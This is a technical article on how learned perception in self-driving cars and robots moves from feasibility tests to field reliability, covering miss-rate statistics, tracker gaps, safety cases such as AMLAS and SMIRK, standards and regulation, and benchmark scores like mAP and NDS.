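# From Feasibility Study to Field Reliability: Learned Perception in Robots and Vehicles

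## What a feasibility study shows and what deployment requires

Self-driving cars, delivery robots, drones and robot arms must detect what is around them to move safely. Engineers increasingly use neural networks for this, which are programs that learn from examples. For a car, the examples are camera images or laser scans in which people have marked every vehicle and pedestrian. After training on enough of them, the network can mark new ones by itself. Learned perception is software trained in this way to turn sensor readings into statements about the surroundings, such as "car, 20 m ahead". An embodied platform is a machine that acts physically on such statements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of an international workshop, describes platforms other than cars, such as an underwater vehicle that runs neural networks on sonar data while it follows pipes and cables,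 and a drone that looks for a fire on the wall of a building, flies up to it and sprays it.

Before release, developers test whether the network works at all by scoring it on benchmark datasets, running it in simulation and trying it on a test track or in a laboratory. Such a feasibility study shows that a component can do a task under stated test conditions. Field reliability is how rarely the component contributes to a dangerous failure in real operation, per kilometre, per hour or per task. This figure is meaningful only for a given operational design domain, the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the makers intend the system. According to the workshop report, most deployed autonomous systems work only within such limits. Its contributors think the limits are often sensible engineering, but they also see a gap between demonstrating autonomy in a realistic setting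 and building a system that copes with the full complexity of the world.

### From the sensor to the brakes

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) analyses an existing detector for the case where a car driving at 40 km/h through a small city approaches another car that has stopped in its lane. The moving car carries a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and delivers ten scans a second. A frame is one scan together with the perception output for it.

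The scan goes first to the detector, a neural network that processes each frame separately and draws a box around every car, pedestrian and cyclist it finds. The tracker then links each object's boxes across frames to estimate its path and speed, and briefly predicts its position when a box is missing. In the system of Salay and colleagues, the tracker drops a car only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. The planner uses the tracker's list of objects to decide whether to brake, steer or carry on.

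*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) expresses the vehicle's response as R = DP(W + E), where W is the true set of objects around the vehicle, E is the error that sensing and perception add, and DP is the driving policy, the planner's way of choosing an action. The planner receives only the sum W + E, so whether a given error matters depends on how the driving policy responds to it.

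A detector can fail to draw a box around a stopped car that is present in the scan. For a few frames, the tracker keeps the car on the planner's list of objects. If the misses continue, the car drops off the list and the planner does not brake for it. Even a short gap can lead to a collision. In highway-following runs in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 s, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The vehicle had reappeared before the collisions, but the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 s late on average.

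A false detection, or phantom, also originates in the detector and makes the car brake unnecessarily. The tracker's memory can prolong the error. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, found a phantom about 20 m ahead that one tracker maintained for 19 s of recorded driving. They estimate that the unnecessary braking would have reduced the car's speed by a total of about 26 km/h.

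Position errors can have the same effect as a miss or a false detection. If the detector places a stopped car further away than it is, the planner brakes too late; if it places the car too near, the planner brakes unnecessarily. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) classifies errors of distance and speed by whether they make an unsafe situation look safe or a safe one look unsafe. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that how large an error is too large depends on the situation, so no single limit can be given. A sideways error of half a metre may be harmless on an empty road, but on a narrow one it may make an obstacle in the car's path appear to be outside it.

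### Three claims

People often say that a perception system "works" when they mean one of three quite different things.

The capability claim, that the detector can see a stopped car, is the weakest. A demonstration on a few recordings or a few test-track runs supports it if the developers state the conditions and did not tune the detector on those same recordings.

The measured-rate claim quantifies performance under test conditions, for example "in clear daylight, the detector misses the car ahead in no more than 7% of frames". Supporting such a claim requires a test set with a known origin, a reliable record of what was there, a rule for what counts as a detection, and enough frames that a good result is unlikely to be due to chance.

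The operational claim is that, within its operational design domain, the machine using this detector hits stopped cars less often than some stated rate. Supporting that claim requires showing how often the machine encounters a stopped car, which sequences of missed frames would lead to a crash, how often those sequences occur in service, and what the planner and brakes do in response. Safety engineers assemble this evidence into a structured argument called a safety case, for which standards now exist.

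Published safety cases have tended not to connect the measured rate to the operational claim. Salay and colleagues give the example of an earlier template, which contains two sample claims but nothing that connects them. One is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The other is that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them.

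Developers usually measure perception with open-loop tests, in which they replay recorded data and compare the detector's output with the truth. The recording continues unchanged whatever the detector outputs. In a closed-loop test, in simulation or in the world, the output affects how the car moves, which changes what the sensors pick up next. If the car brakes late, it is closer to the obstacle in the next frame, though a good planner may still recover. Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable, and they often suffice for measuring an error rate. But they don't include a planner, so they cannot show which errors end in a crash.

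### What "95% of frames correct" leaves open

Salay and colleagues tested a detector on 1,479 ordinary frames with a car ahead. It missed that car in 5.2% of them, so it was correct about 95% of the time.

A measured detection rate is incomplete because it depends on which objects and frames are counted. Kaul and colleagues note that standard detection scores penalise a missed parked car 50 m away in the next lane as much as a missed car 10 m ahead on a collision course. The rate also depends on the rule for matching detected boxes to real objects. Kaul and colleagues use a rule that rejects any box whose centre is more than 2 m from the true one, so a car placed 2.1 m off counts as a miss, although a real planner might handle the error well.

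A miss rate reported without its sample size and test conditions is weak evidence. Salay and colleagues also tested crowded scenes, but had only 67 such frames with a car ahead. They measured a miss rate of 4.5% on these, slightly lower than the 5.2% on ordinary frames. After allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence, however, they could claim only that the miss rate was at most 6.7% on ordinary frames and at most 11.0% on crowded ones.

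The operational claim requires even more evidence, mainly because the percentage of correct frames doesn't show whether the misses are consecutive. Consider 1,000 approaches to a stopped car, each lasting 55 frames, or about the time it takes to brake comfortably from 40 km/h at ten frames a second. At 95% correct, the detector misses 2,750 of the 55,000 frames. If the misses are spread evenly, with two or three per approach, the tracker bridges them all and there are no collisions. But suppose that 50 of the stopped cars have an unusual shape, and that the detector misses these in every frame and the other 950 in none. The score is still 95%, but the car hits 50 vehicles unless another sensor or a human driver intervenes.

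Real detectors lie somewhere between these extremes. Salay and colleagues calculate that a dangerous interruption of braking needs at least 14 missed frames, which is very unlikely if misses are independent. They assume independence for typical cars but say it fails for unusual ones, where a detector that misses one frame will probably miss all the following frames too. Long gaps do occur in recorded data. Kaul and colleagues show a car directly ahead that went unmatched for 38 frames, about 19 s at that dataset's two frames a second, and another that went unmatched for about 16 s.

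Closed-loop results support the same conclusion. Piazzoni and colleagues put artificial perception errors into a driving simulator, where an open-source driving system followed another vehicle to a red light. More runs avoided a collision as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but further increases brought no improvement. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. The study tested one driving system with hand-made errors, so the 75% figure should not be applied to other cars, but gap length probably matters more than the average detection rate in them too.

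In another test, a pedestrian crossed the road and the detector found the pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker repeatedly failed to link these detections and treated the pedestrian as a new object. Without a history of positions, the system could not estimate the pedestrian's speed or predict that the two paths would meet. When the tracker failed about half the time, the car did not brake. So even correct detection in 100% of frames would not be enough to establish the operational claim.

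The score can also make a perception system look worse than it is. Kaul and colleagues estimated how much braking or steering each perception error would demand, and between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for concern. They recommend using their own scores to find failures worth a closer look, and explicitly not to certify safety. That limit is sensible because the underlying tests are open-loop.

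### Why learned components are harder to argue for

Engineers of conventional software begin with a specification, although the software can also fail and proving it safe is laborious. For example, the rule "brake hard once the remaining distance falls to v²/2a", where v is the speed and a is the strongest available deceleration, covers every speed the car can reach, including untested ones. A reviewer can check that the rule is physically correct and that the code implements it.

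No one has written a rule that specifies what counts as a "car" or "pedestrian". *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that perception may be inherently unspecifiable, and this difficulty is why developers train networks on examples. The examples are a poor substitute for a specification, which covers a potentially infinite set of inputs. A training set, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues, is necessarily incomplete and not guaranteed to represent future inputs. Developers can partly compensate by specifying the data they want and checking what they collect against that, or by restricting the learned component to choosing among behaviours already known to be safe. Neither remedy defines the correct output for a scan unlike any in the collection, and the 2026 workshop report still lists specifying the correctness of a vision pipeline as an open problem.

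A network is also limited by its data. The frames behind the 5.2% figure were recorded on clear summer days in and around one small German city. The figure does not show how well the network works in snow, and a test set from the same recordings will not reveal a weakness there, because it contains no snow either. When developers retrain the network with new examples to fix one weakness, they have to measure the miss rates again, since its behaviour in other conditions may have changed.

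The third difficulty is that a learned component can produce a wrong output even when the sensor delivers a clean scan, the processor computes correctly, and the code contains no bug. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) calls the weaknesses behind such failures functional insufficiencies, either of specification or of performance. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) traces these insufficiencies through a driving example and pairs the weaknesses of individual elements with triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose them.

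Reflective clothing may be one such condition. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, warns that clothing which makes pedestrians conspicuous to drivers may hide them from automatic emergency braking. In the trial, described in Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*, three 2023 models drove at 40 km/h towards a dummy that crossed a dark or dimly lit track in various clothes, and two of the cars hit it in most runs. The institute's president asked carmakers to adjust their systems rather than repair them. Conventional safety work, which mainly looks for broken parts, would not have found this problem. The effect also varies between cars. In similar night-time tests by the American motoring association AAA, high-visibility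 clothing had effects ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

### What feasibility studies are good for

None of this makes early testing a waste of time. A small trial is very good at killing a bad design. If a car fails in one approach out of ten, thirty test approaches will expose it with a probability of about 96%. AAA's track tests of 2019 put night-time pedestrian avoidance at zero, and nobody needed a million kilometres of driving to see that those systems were not ready for the dark. (By 2025 the figure was 60%.)

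The same thirty approaches are nearly useless for confirming that a design is good. A car that fails once in 10,000 approaches has a 99.7% chance of passing all thirty. If it meets a stopped car every 500 m, as Salay and colleagues assume for city driving, it will crash once every 5,000 km on average, which no operator could accept.

Early studies also show developers where to look next. When Piazzoni and colleagues gave their simulated car near-perfect perception in one pedestrian scenario, it still failed because of a weakness in the planner, so a better detector would not have helped. In the stopped-car study by Salay and colleagues, crowded scenes made up 3.5% of the data but contributed almost nine-tenths of the estimated upper limit on dangerous sequences of misses. The detector did no worse in crowds, but there were only 67 crowded frames, and the cautious allowance for such a small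 sample dominated the estimate. This finding, which required no time on the road, would help a team plan its next month of data collection.

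## Stating the operational claim and the argument for it

A team can plan its data collection only after it has written down the claim that the data must support. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) show how to derive such a claim from an ordinary driving rule. In their example, a self-driving car with a stereo camera approaches a pedestrian crossing in a town and must stop "if a pedestrian is crossing". They turn this rule, which would apply equally to a car without neural networks, into a set of requirements for a detector. One requirement is that the detector must place every pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position.

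Getting from the rule to the 50 cm figure takes five decisions: where the car may drive, what can go wrong there, how much harm is tolerable, how much of that harm perception may cause, and what the detector must therefore achieve.

### Where the car may drive and what can go wrong

The car in the example operates on British roads, in daylight and in variable weather. Every exclusion saves some work but creates other work. A team that rules out darkness needs no night images or night tests, but the car must detect dusk and either stop safely or return control to a driver. Gauerhof and colleagues leave that handover to the safety case for the whole vehicle, which is reasonable as long as someone writes that safety case.

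"Variable weather" is too vague to test against. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific example for a stop-sign detector. It lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three for how much of the sign is hidden and three for damage to the sign. These yield 1,728 combinations, and the paper calls for sample images of each one that can occur.

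Some boundaries are assumptions about other people. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. No carmaker can enforce this, and *Risk Management Core* (2023) gives an example in which it is false. A car has a rule to stop at a crosswalk when a pedestrian is near it, but a pedestrian crosses the road some way before the crosswalk, so the rule does not apply and the car continues at its target speed. A perfect detector would not help, which is why engineers list hazards for the whole vehicle before they turn to perception.

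The list for the crossing starts with two entries: the car fails to stop for someone, or it stops when no one is there and the car behind hits it. Gauerhof and colleagues work through only the first. A real case would need to cover both, because developers can nearly always reduce misses by accepting more false alarms.

### How much harm is tolerable

The acceptance criterion sets the rate of harm that the machine must not exceed. The easiest criterion to explain to the public is "no worse than a human", which engineers call a positive risk balance. But it is hard to choose which human drivers to compare against. Average crash statistics include drunk and exhausted drivers, as well as driving at night and in snow, which the car may avoid. A fair comparison uses careful drivers on the same roads in the same conditions, but those figures are often hard to find. The average can also improve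 while one group becomes worse off, for example if car occupants are safer but pedestrians are in more danger.

A fixed limit on the rate of harm avoids the comparison. The 2022 European type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Another tradition in safety engineering sets the limit so low that a new technical system adds almost nothing to people's existing risk of death. Such limits are clear, but learned perception may be unable to meet them, and even if it does, a team may be unable to show it.

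Developers can also aim to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. This pushes them to keep reducing risk as technology improves. However, ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk. A sign recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200 may be the best anyone can build at a reasonable price, but a car that relied on it would still regularly drive through junctions where it should have stopped.

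The sensible choice is to set a numerical ceiling on risk, which can be based on careful human driving, and to apply ALARP below it. A team that cannot get under the ceiling at a reasonable cost should not deploy, however good its engineering.

### From a tolerated rate to 50 cm

The ceiling applies to the whole vehicle, so the team has to divide it among hazards and components. Suppose it adopts 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, assigns a tenth of that to collisions at crossings, and allots half of that tenth to perception and half to the planner, the brakes and everything else. Perception may then cause at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour at crossings. If the car meets an occupied crossing ten times an hour and one collision in ten is fatal, perception may cause at most one collision in 200 million encounters. These figures are invented, and different ones could change the limit substantially (if half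 the collisions were fatal, it would be one in a billion). But a reviewer can dispute each of them, which would be impossible if the team gave the requirement without a derivation.

Paterson and colleagues describe a similar method for stop signs. The team decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, for instance by comparing the car with a careful and competent driver, and accounts for how many signs the car will encounter. It then works out from the camera's frame rate and the decision logic how many frames per sign the detector must get right. Their requirements are correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 m, a false detection in fewer than 1% of frames, and an estimated position within 1.2 m of the true one. But they give no figures for the intermediate steps, so nobody can check whether 95% is strict enough. The 1% limit also looks generous. At 30 frames a second,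 it would allow a false stop sign about every three seconds on average, and the tracker would have to suppress nearly all of them.

Gauerhof and colleagues start from the braking distance. They assume that a car travelling at 60 km/h on a damp road slows by 20 km/h every second, and conclude that it needs around 50 m to stop. This appears to be a mistake. At that rate the car would stop in three seconds and cover 25 m; it would travel 50 m in that time if it didn't brake. The longer distance is useful, since it leaves the car 1.5 s at full speed to detect the pedestrian and decide what to do. But they could just as easily have underestimated the distance, and every later requirement would then have been based on that error.

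At 50 m, the detector must find every pedestrian on or close to the crossing. It may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame out of five, because the component that receives its output ignores changes that last a single frame. It must also locate each pedestrian to within 50 cm, a figure supported only by an assessment that it leaves enough margin.

A position tolerance such as 50 cm makes sense only together with the driving rule that uses it. In the same example, the car treats a pedestrian within one metre of the crossing as intending to cross, and anyone further away as not. Someone standing 80 cm from the crossing could appear at 1.3 m, which is within the tolerance, and the car would not stop. Widening the zone to 1.5 m would solve the problem but cause more unnecessary stops.

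### Drawing the argument

The safety case for even one detector can run to dozens of documents, so engineers usually draw its structure as a tree, most often in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim sits at the top. A strategy below it explains how several smaller claims together support it, and the lowest claims rest on evidence such as test reports. Boxes at the side hold context, assumptions and justifications.

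For the crossing, the top claim could be that the detector meets its requirements on British roads in daylight. The strategy might be to argue separately about good and bad weather. The bad-weather branch would contain the claim that the detector misses no more than one frame in five in heavy rain, supported by the results of a rain test. The assumption that pedestrians cross only at the crossing would appear beside the top claim, where critics can find and challenge it.

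The tree is useful only if the small claims together establish the large one. To help with this, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York present AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method with template trees for six stages of development. They use the stop-sign detector as the example throughout all six stages.

The team begins with scoping, in which it describes the vehicle, the surroundings and the detector's role, and writes safety requirements that would apply to any technology, such as the 95%-of-frames requirement above. It then translates these into quantities that the network's developers can measure. The example uses a mean average precision of at least 0.90 and requires the same score across the whole range of rain, fog and glare. This benchmark score combines misses, false alarms and the placement of boxes. The team must show that a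 detector with this score satisfies the original requirements. This is probably the weakest step in the example, because the score can stay at 0.90 while false alarms fall and misses rise.

Data management comes next. The images have to be relevant to the car's surroundings, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. The team divides them into a development set, an internal test set and a verification set that it keeps away from the developers. The images in the example come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not apply in Britain. There are also too many speed limit signs and too few pictures of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic images of rain.

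The developers then train many candidate networks and record why they chose one. People who were not involved in the training then test the chosen network on the verification set, which deliberately overrepresents difficult scenes, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They can supplement the tests with formal verification, a mathematical proof that, for a given image, fog below a certain level will not change the network's answer. These proofs cover only the images examined, and they still require too much computation for many of the networks that industry uses.

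The sixth stage is deployment. The computer in the car may have to store the network's weights with less precision, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. The team also sets up monitoring to track the detector's performance and check whether the original hazard analysis still holds. Such an analysis can easily be incomplete. When a team applied AMLAS to a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer, clinical use revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design.

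Paterson and colleagues admit that they do not yet know how to define precise metrics for the requirements, justify the data properties on safety grounds, or keep the evidence valid throughout the system's life. AMLAS also explicitly assumes that someone has already derived the right safety requirements, so the acceptance criterion is not part of the argument tree.

An argument for a factory robot can instead put the criterion at the top. Present designs of automated guided vehicles, the driverless trucks that move material around a plant, do not rely on machine learning for safety. Human forklift drivers are more flexible, partly because they can see when a worker signals them to go first. A robot could learn to recognise that gesture, and the dangerous failure would be detecting it when nobody had made it.

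The safety case for such a robot has two branches below the top claim. The first argues that the robot wrongly sees the gesture in no more than one of N cases, where N comes from a comparison with human operators. This branch relies on a final test with data that the developers have never used, and the test must be large enough that the chance of wrongly confirming the limit is tiny, for example one in 10,000. It also needs monitoring in operation, because the result no longer holds if the robot moves to a plant with different lighting. The second branch argues that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) because the developers kept improving the data, the training and the monitoring until more effort brought little benefit. Separating the branches is useful because it requires the developers both to pass the test and to make any improvement that takes little effort.

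Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection*, a guide to using AI to detect people in industrial settings, follows much the same sequence as AMLAS. It starts with safety requirements, then covers data collection, the choice of algorithm, evaluation and mitigation.

### A pedestrian brake in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to a working system and published the result, including the code and 185 GB of images. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians. When the radar finds an object that the car is on course to hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A filter then rejects images that look unlike the training data, and a few simple rules exclude physically implausible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If the detection passes every check, the car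 brakes at full force.

The domain is deliberately easy and exists only in a simulator. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. Even so, the safety case needed 34 separate items, from requirement lists to test logs.

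Borg and colleagues considered two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing. A miss is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for nothing can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. They limited misses within 50 m to 7% and false alarms within 80 m to 0.1% per image. They based their requirements largely on the pedestrian-crossing example and other earlier work, with some checking in simulation, rather than on a tolerated rate of injuries.

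SMIRK also has a version of the one-in-five rule: in 99% of sequences of five images, the network may miss the pedestrian at most once. This is much stricter than the 7% limit. If misses were independent, a network that missed 7% of images would miss two or more out of five in about 4% of sequences. Meeting the rule would require a miss rate of about 3.3%. A team that writes several requirements for the same failure should do this calculation early, because developers may otherwise aim for the wrong requirement.

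On the internal test images, the network had a low miss rate, 0.31% within 50 m, but it produced too many false alarms. The developers had chosen the detector's confidence threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on the development images, but the rate on the test images was 0.42%, or 444 false alarms in 105,588 images. The development images had included cylinders as objects to ignore, whereas the test images contained cones and spheres, and the network detected some of these as people.

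Even the 0.42% figure makes the network look better than it is, because nearly all the test images showed a pedestrian and only about 4,100 did not. If most of the false alarms came from those 4,100 images, as seems likely, the network wrongly reported a pedestrian in roughly one in ten of them.

The filter for unfamiliar images cut the 444 false alarms to 13, well within the limit, but it also led to 20 more missed pedestrians. It works only for objects at least 10 m away, because its results at close range were highly unreliable. It also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single wrong decision about a pedestrian would prevent braking for the rest of the approach.

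For tests of the whole system, the authors identified 2,754 combinations of conditions and reduced them to 38 scenarios that together include every pair of settings at least once. They also planned to repeat the scenarios with small random changes. Covering every pair is an efficient way to find failures that depend on one or two conditions, but it could miss a failure that needs three at once. For example, none of the 38 scenarios includes a child running straight across the road.

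Borg and colleagues warn that simulated data is a particularly poor source of non-pedestrian examples, and that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) add that the argument is huge even for such a restricted domain, and that it is still unclear whether it is complete and detailed enough.

### A driverless regional train

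Zeller and Schnitzer, who work at Siemens, describe a project that built an example safety case for a driverless regional train. A neural network has to take over one of the driver's tasks, detecting obstacles on the track. To avoid missing anything important, the team started from a list of 22 known problems with AI, such as inaccurate labels, unsuitable data sources and lack of robustness. They adapted each problem to the train (robustness has to cover fog and heavy rain), wrote a requirement that could be checked against evidence, and assigned the check to a phase of development.

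The project found usable methods for most of the list. These include statistical checks for several of the data problems, robustness tests for sensitivity to small changes, and reviews for poor documentation. The network can also run in shadow mode during normal service, processing real sensor data without controlling the train.

Four problems remained open. The project could not show that synthetic images were close enough to real ones, and the authors know of no publication that has done so sufficiently. It had no adequate way to find the rare difficult cases in the train's domain and show that the network could handle them. It did not address the network's uncertainty about its own outputs. It also did not apply the available methods for noticing when operating conditions drift away from the training data. (The authors set aside a related concern, that the obstacles themselves might change,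 on the grounds that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train.)

All four matter greatly for field reliability because they concern what happens when operation differs from the tests. The rest of the argument has limits too. Its thresholds often depend on expert judgement, since it may be impossible to determine how much a weakness affects the train's safety. The authors do not claim that the list of 22 is complete, and the case covers only certain functions. They report no detection rate or collision rate, so their study is more useful for learning how to organise evidence than for judging how safe such a train would be.

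### What standards and laws require

ISO 26262, one of several overlapping standards that carmakers use, covers faults, meaning broken hardware and design mistakes. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved can still prevent harm. They use these ratings to assign one of four integrity levels, A to D. For software, the level determines which development methods they should use but does not set a failure rate.

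ISO 21448 covers cases where a network runs exactly as designed and still overlooks a pedestrian. Developers test known hazardous scenarios and then search for unknown ones. They must define acceptance criteria, choosing the figures themselves, and judge whether the remaining risk is small enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds a safety life cycle for AI in vehicles. It covers the choice and design of the AI system, the data, a safety analysis, and verification and validation, and each phase produces evidence for an assurance argument. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that the document does not specify the safety requirements the AI must fulfil.

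UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, makes the safety case its main requirement. It lists many topics, and developers must address each one or explain why they have not. It also calls for independent assessment and feedback from operation, but it does not prescribe a technology or a pass mark. Readers therefore cannot infer a failure rate from a statement of compliance with any of these standards.

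Legal requirements vary more. The European type-approval rules of 2022 require makers of fully automated vehicles to define acceptance criteria, show the authorities that they meet them, and report on safety in service. Makers may use a measure other than the indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour if they can justify it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a human benchmark by requiring the government's safety principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent drivers. American federal law has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles against technical standards, without prior approval.

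The EU adopted a new machinery regulation in 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A forklift that recognises gestures might well qualify, although it is debatable whether a network that stops learning before delivery counts as self-evolving. Rules in this area change often, so a team has to check the text in force in each market.

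### Looking for reasons to doubt

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has argued that engineers asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the crucial dangers, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

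Developers of learned perception have even more opportunities for this, because they choose the test images, the score and the threshold. They can report the same 444 false alarms as 0.42% of all images or as about a tenth of the images without a pedestrian.

Engineers usually respond to these doubts by including them in the case. They write down specific reasons why a claim might be false, which they call defeaters. They must answer each one with evidence, a design change or a narrower claim, or openly record it as a risk that someone has accepted.

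Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, do something close to this. They mark the points in the tree where a claim needs a separate argument for why anyone should believe it. Test results are such a point, because a safety case that relies on them contains a hidden implication:

E(s) > t ⇒ P(G) > p

Here E(s) is the score on a test sample s, and t is the target for that score. P(G) is the probability that the detector meets its safety guarantee G over the whole domain, and it must exceed p. Anyone who accepts the implication must believe that the sample represents the domain and can reveal the faults that matter, that the score is related to the guarantee, and that the result extends to situations nobody thought of.

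Burton and colleagues tested part of this on a pedestrian detector, using 383 street images from Munich. They looked for features inside the network that respond to the lower half of the body, then covered that half of each detected pedestrian. Ten such features were active in 80% to 85% of cases before the lower body was covered and in 5% to 25% afterward. The network apparently relies on legs to some extent. Testing on an ordinary set of images with partly hidden pedestrians would give a miss rate but not reveal this cause.

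This is a specific reason to doubt that the detector works when a parked car hides someone's legs, but it doesn't prove that the detector fails. In one of the images that Burton and colleagues print, the detector still finds a woman whose lower half they have covered. The obvious next step is to test it on pedestrians behind cars, walls and prams, and to report the result separately from the overall score.

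Recording doubts works only as well as the people who supply them, so at least some should come from outside the development team.

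## What benchmark scores measure and predict

A safety case based on test results needs some reason to believe that the test score is related to safety. For object detectors, the score is nearly always some form of average precision, which critics have long said has little to do with driving. Simulator experiments only partly support this criticism. They show that these scores predict fairly well which of several detectors will make a given car drive best, but not how often that car will crash.

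### From boxes to average precision

A detector attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to every box it draws, and the developers choose a threshold below which the car ignores a box. Precision is the share of the remaining boxes that match a real object. Recall is the share of real objects that have a matching box. Lowering the threshold can only raise recall, but it usually lowers precision because more false boxes get through.

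Suppose a scene contains five cars and the detector draws six boxes. Four boxes each match a different car, two match nothing, and the fifth car has no box. The table lists the boxes from most to least confident, with the precision and recall when the threshold is set just below each box's confidence.

| Confidence | Matches a car? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
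| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | yes | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the precision values at the correct boxes divided by the number of real cars, or (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67)/5 = 0.68. The car without a box adds nothing to the sum. Benchmarks differ in the details of this calculation, and they differ more in what they accept as a match.

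One of the most widely used benchmarks is nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced it, matches a box to an object of the same class if their centres are close enough on the ground. The benchmark computes average precision for four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m) and takes the mean. If the box with confidence 0.70 in the example is 0.8 m off, it counts as a false alarm at the 0.5 m limit, and average precision at that limit falls to (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.50)/5 = 0.50. The mean over all four limits is then 0.64. Averaging these means over ten object classes gives the mean average precision, or mAP.

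The older KITTI benchmark instead requires a detected car's box to overlap the true box by at least 70%. Overlap rules penalize small position errors heavily for narrow objects, because a slightly misplaced box may not overlap a pedestrian at all. When the nuScenes team applied an overlap rule to published detectors, some scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles, and the ranking on bicycles changed.

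### The nuScenes Detection Score

A planner needs to know more than where an object is, so nuScenes also has a combined score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS):

NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, e))] / 10

The sum runs over five average errors e, which the benchmark measures only on boxes that match an object. These are the errors in position (metres), size, heading (radians), speed (metres per second), and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. Half the score therefore comes from finding objects and half from describing them accurately.

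Two detectors from 2019, the lidar-based PointPillars and the camera-based MonoDIS, show why the second half matters. Their mAP on the test set was practically the same, but PointPillars scores (1.525 + 0.48 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.68 + 0.63)/10, or 45%, while MonoDIS scores only 38%, mainly because its speed estimates are poor. Its average speed error of 1.55 m/s is above the cap of 1, so it earns no points for speed, and an error of 10 m/s would have given it the same score.

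| Result on the nuScenes test set | PointPillars (lidar) | MonoDIS (camera) |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| NDS | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| Average precision, cars | 68.4% | 47.8% |
| Average precision, pedestrians | 59.7% | 37.0% |
| Average precision, bicycles | 1.1% | 24.5% |
| Average position error | 0.52 m | 0.74 m |
| Average speed error | 0.32 m/s | 1.55 m/s |
| Average longest gap in tracking | 5.9 s | 3.4 s |

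The last row comes from a separate tracking test in which both detectors fed the same tracker. MonoDIS did better there despite its lower NDS. Long gaps are more dangerous than scattered misses, so a team might reasonably prefer MonoDIS in some respects, and would certainly hesitate to use PointPillars on a street full of cyclists. Neither mAP nor NDS shows this conflict.

PointPillars' average precision for bicycles rose from 1.1% to 30% when the nuScenes team counted only bicycles on roads and pavements. The bicycles elsewhere were probably parked and partly hidden. Most of them would never have crossed the car's path, but the benchmark gave each the same weight as a moving cyclist.

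### Equal scores, unequal danger

Two detectors can have the same average precision even if one is far more likely to cause a crash. Suppose a scene has five cars 10 m away and five 50 m away. If one detector misses two of the near cars, another misses two of the distant ones, and neither raises a false alarm, both have an average precision of 0.80, but the first is the more dangerous.

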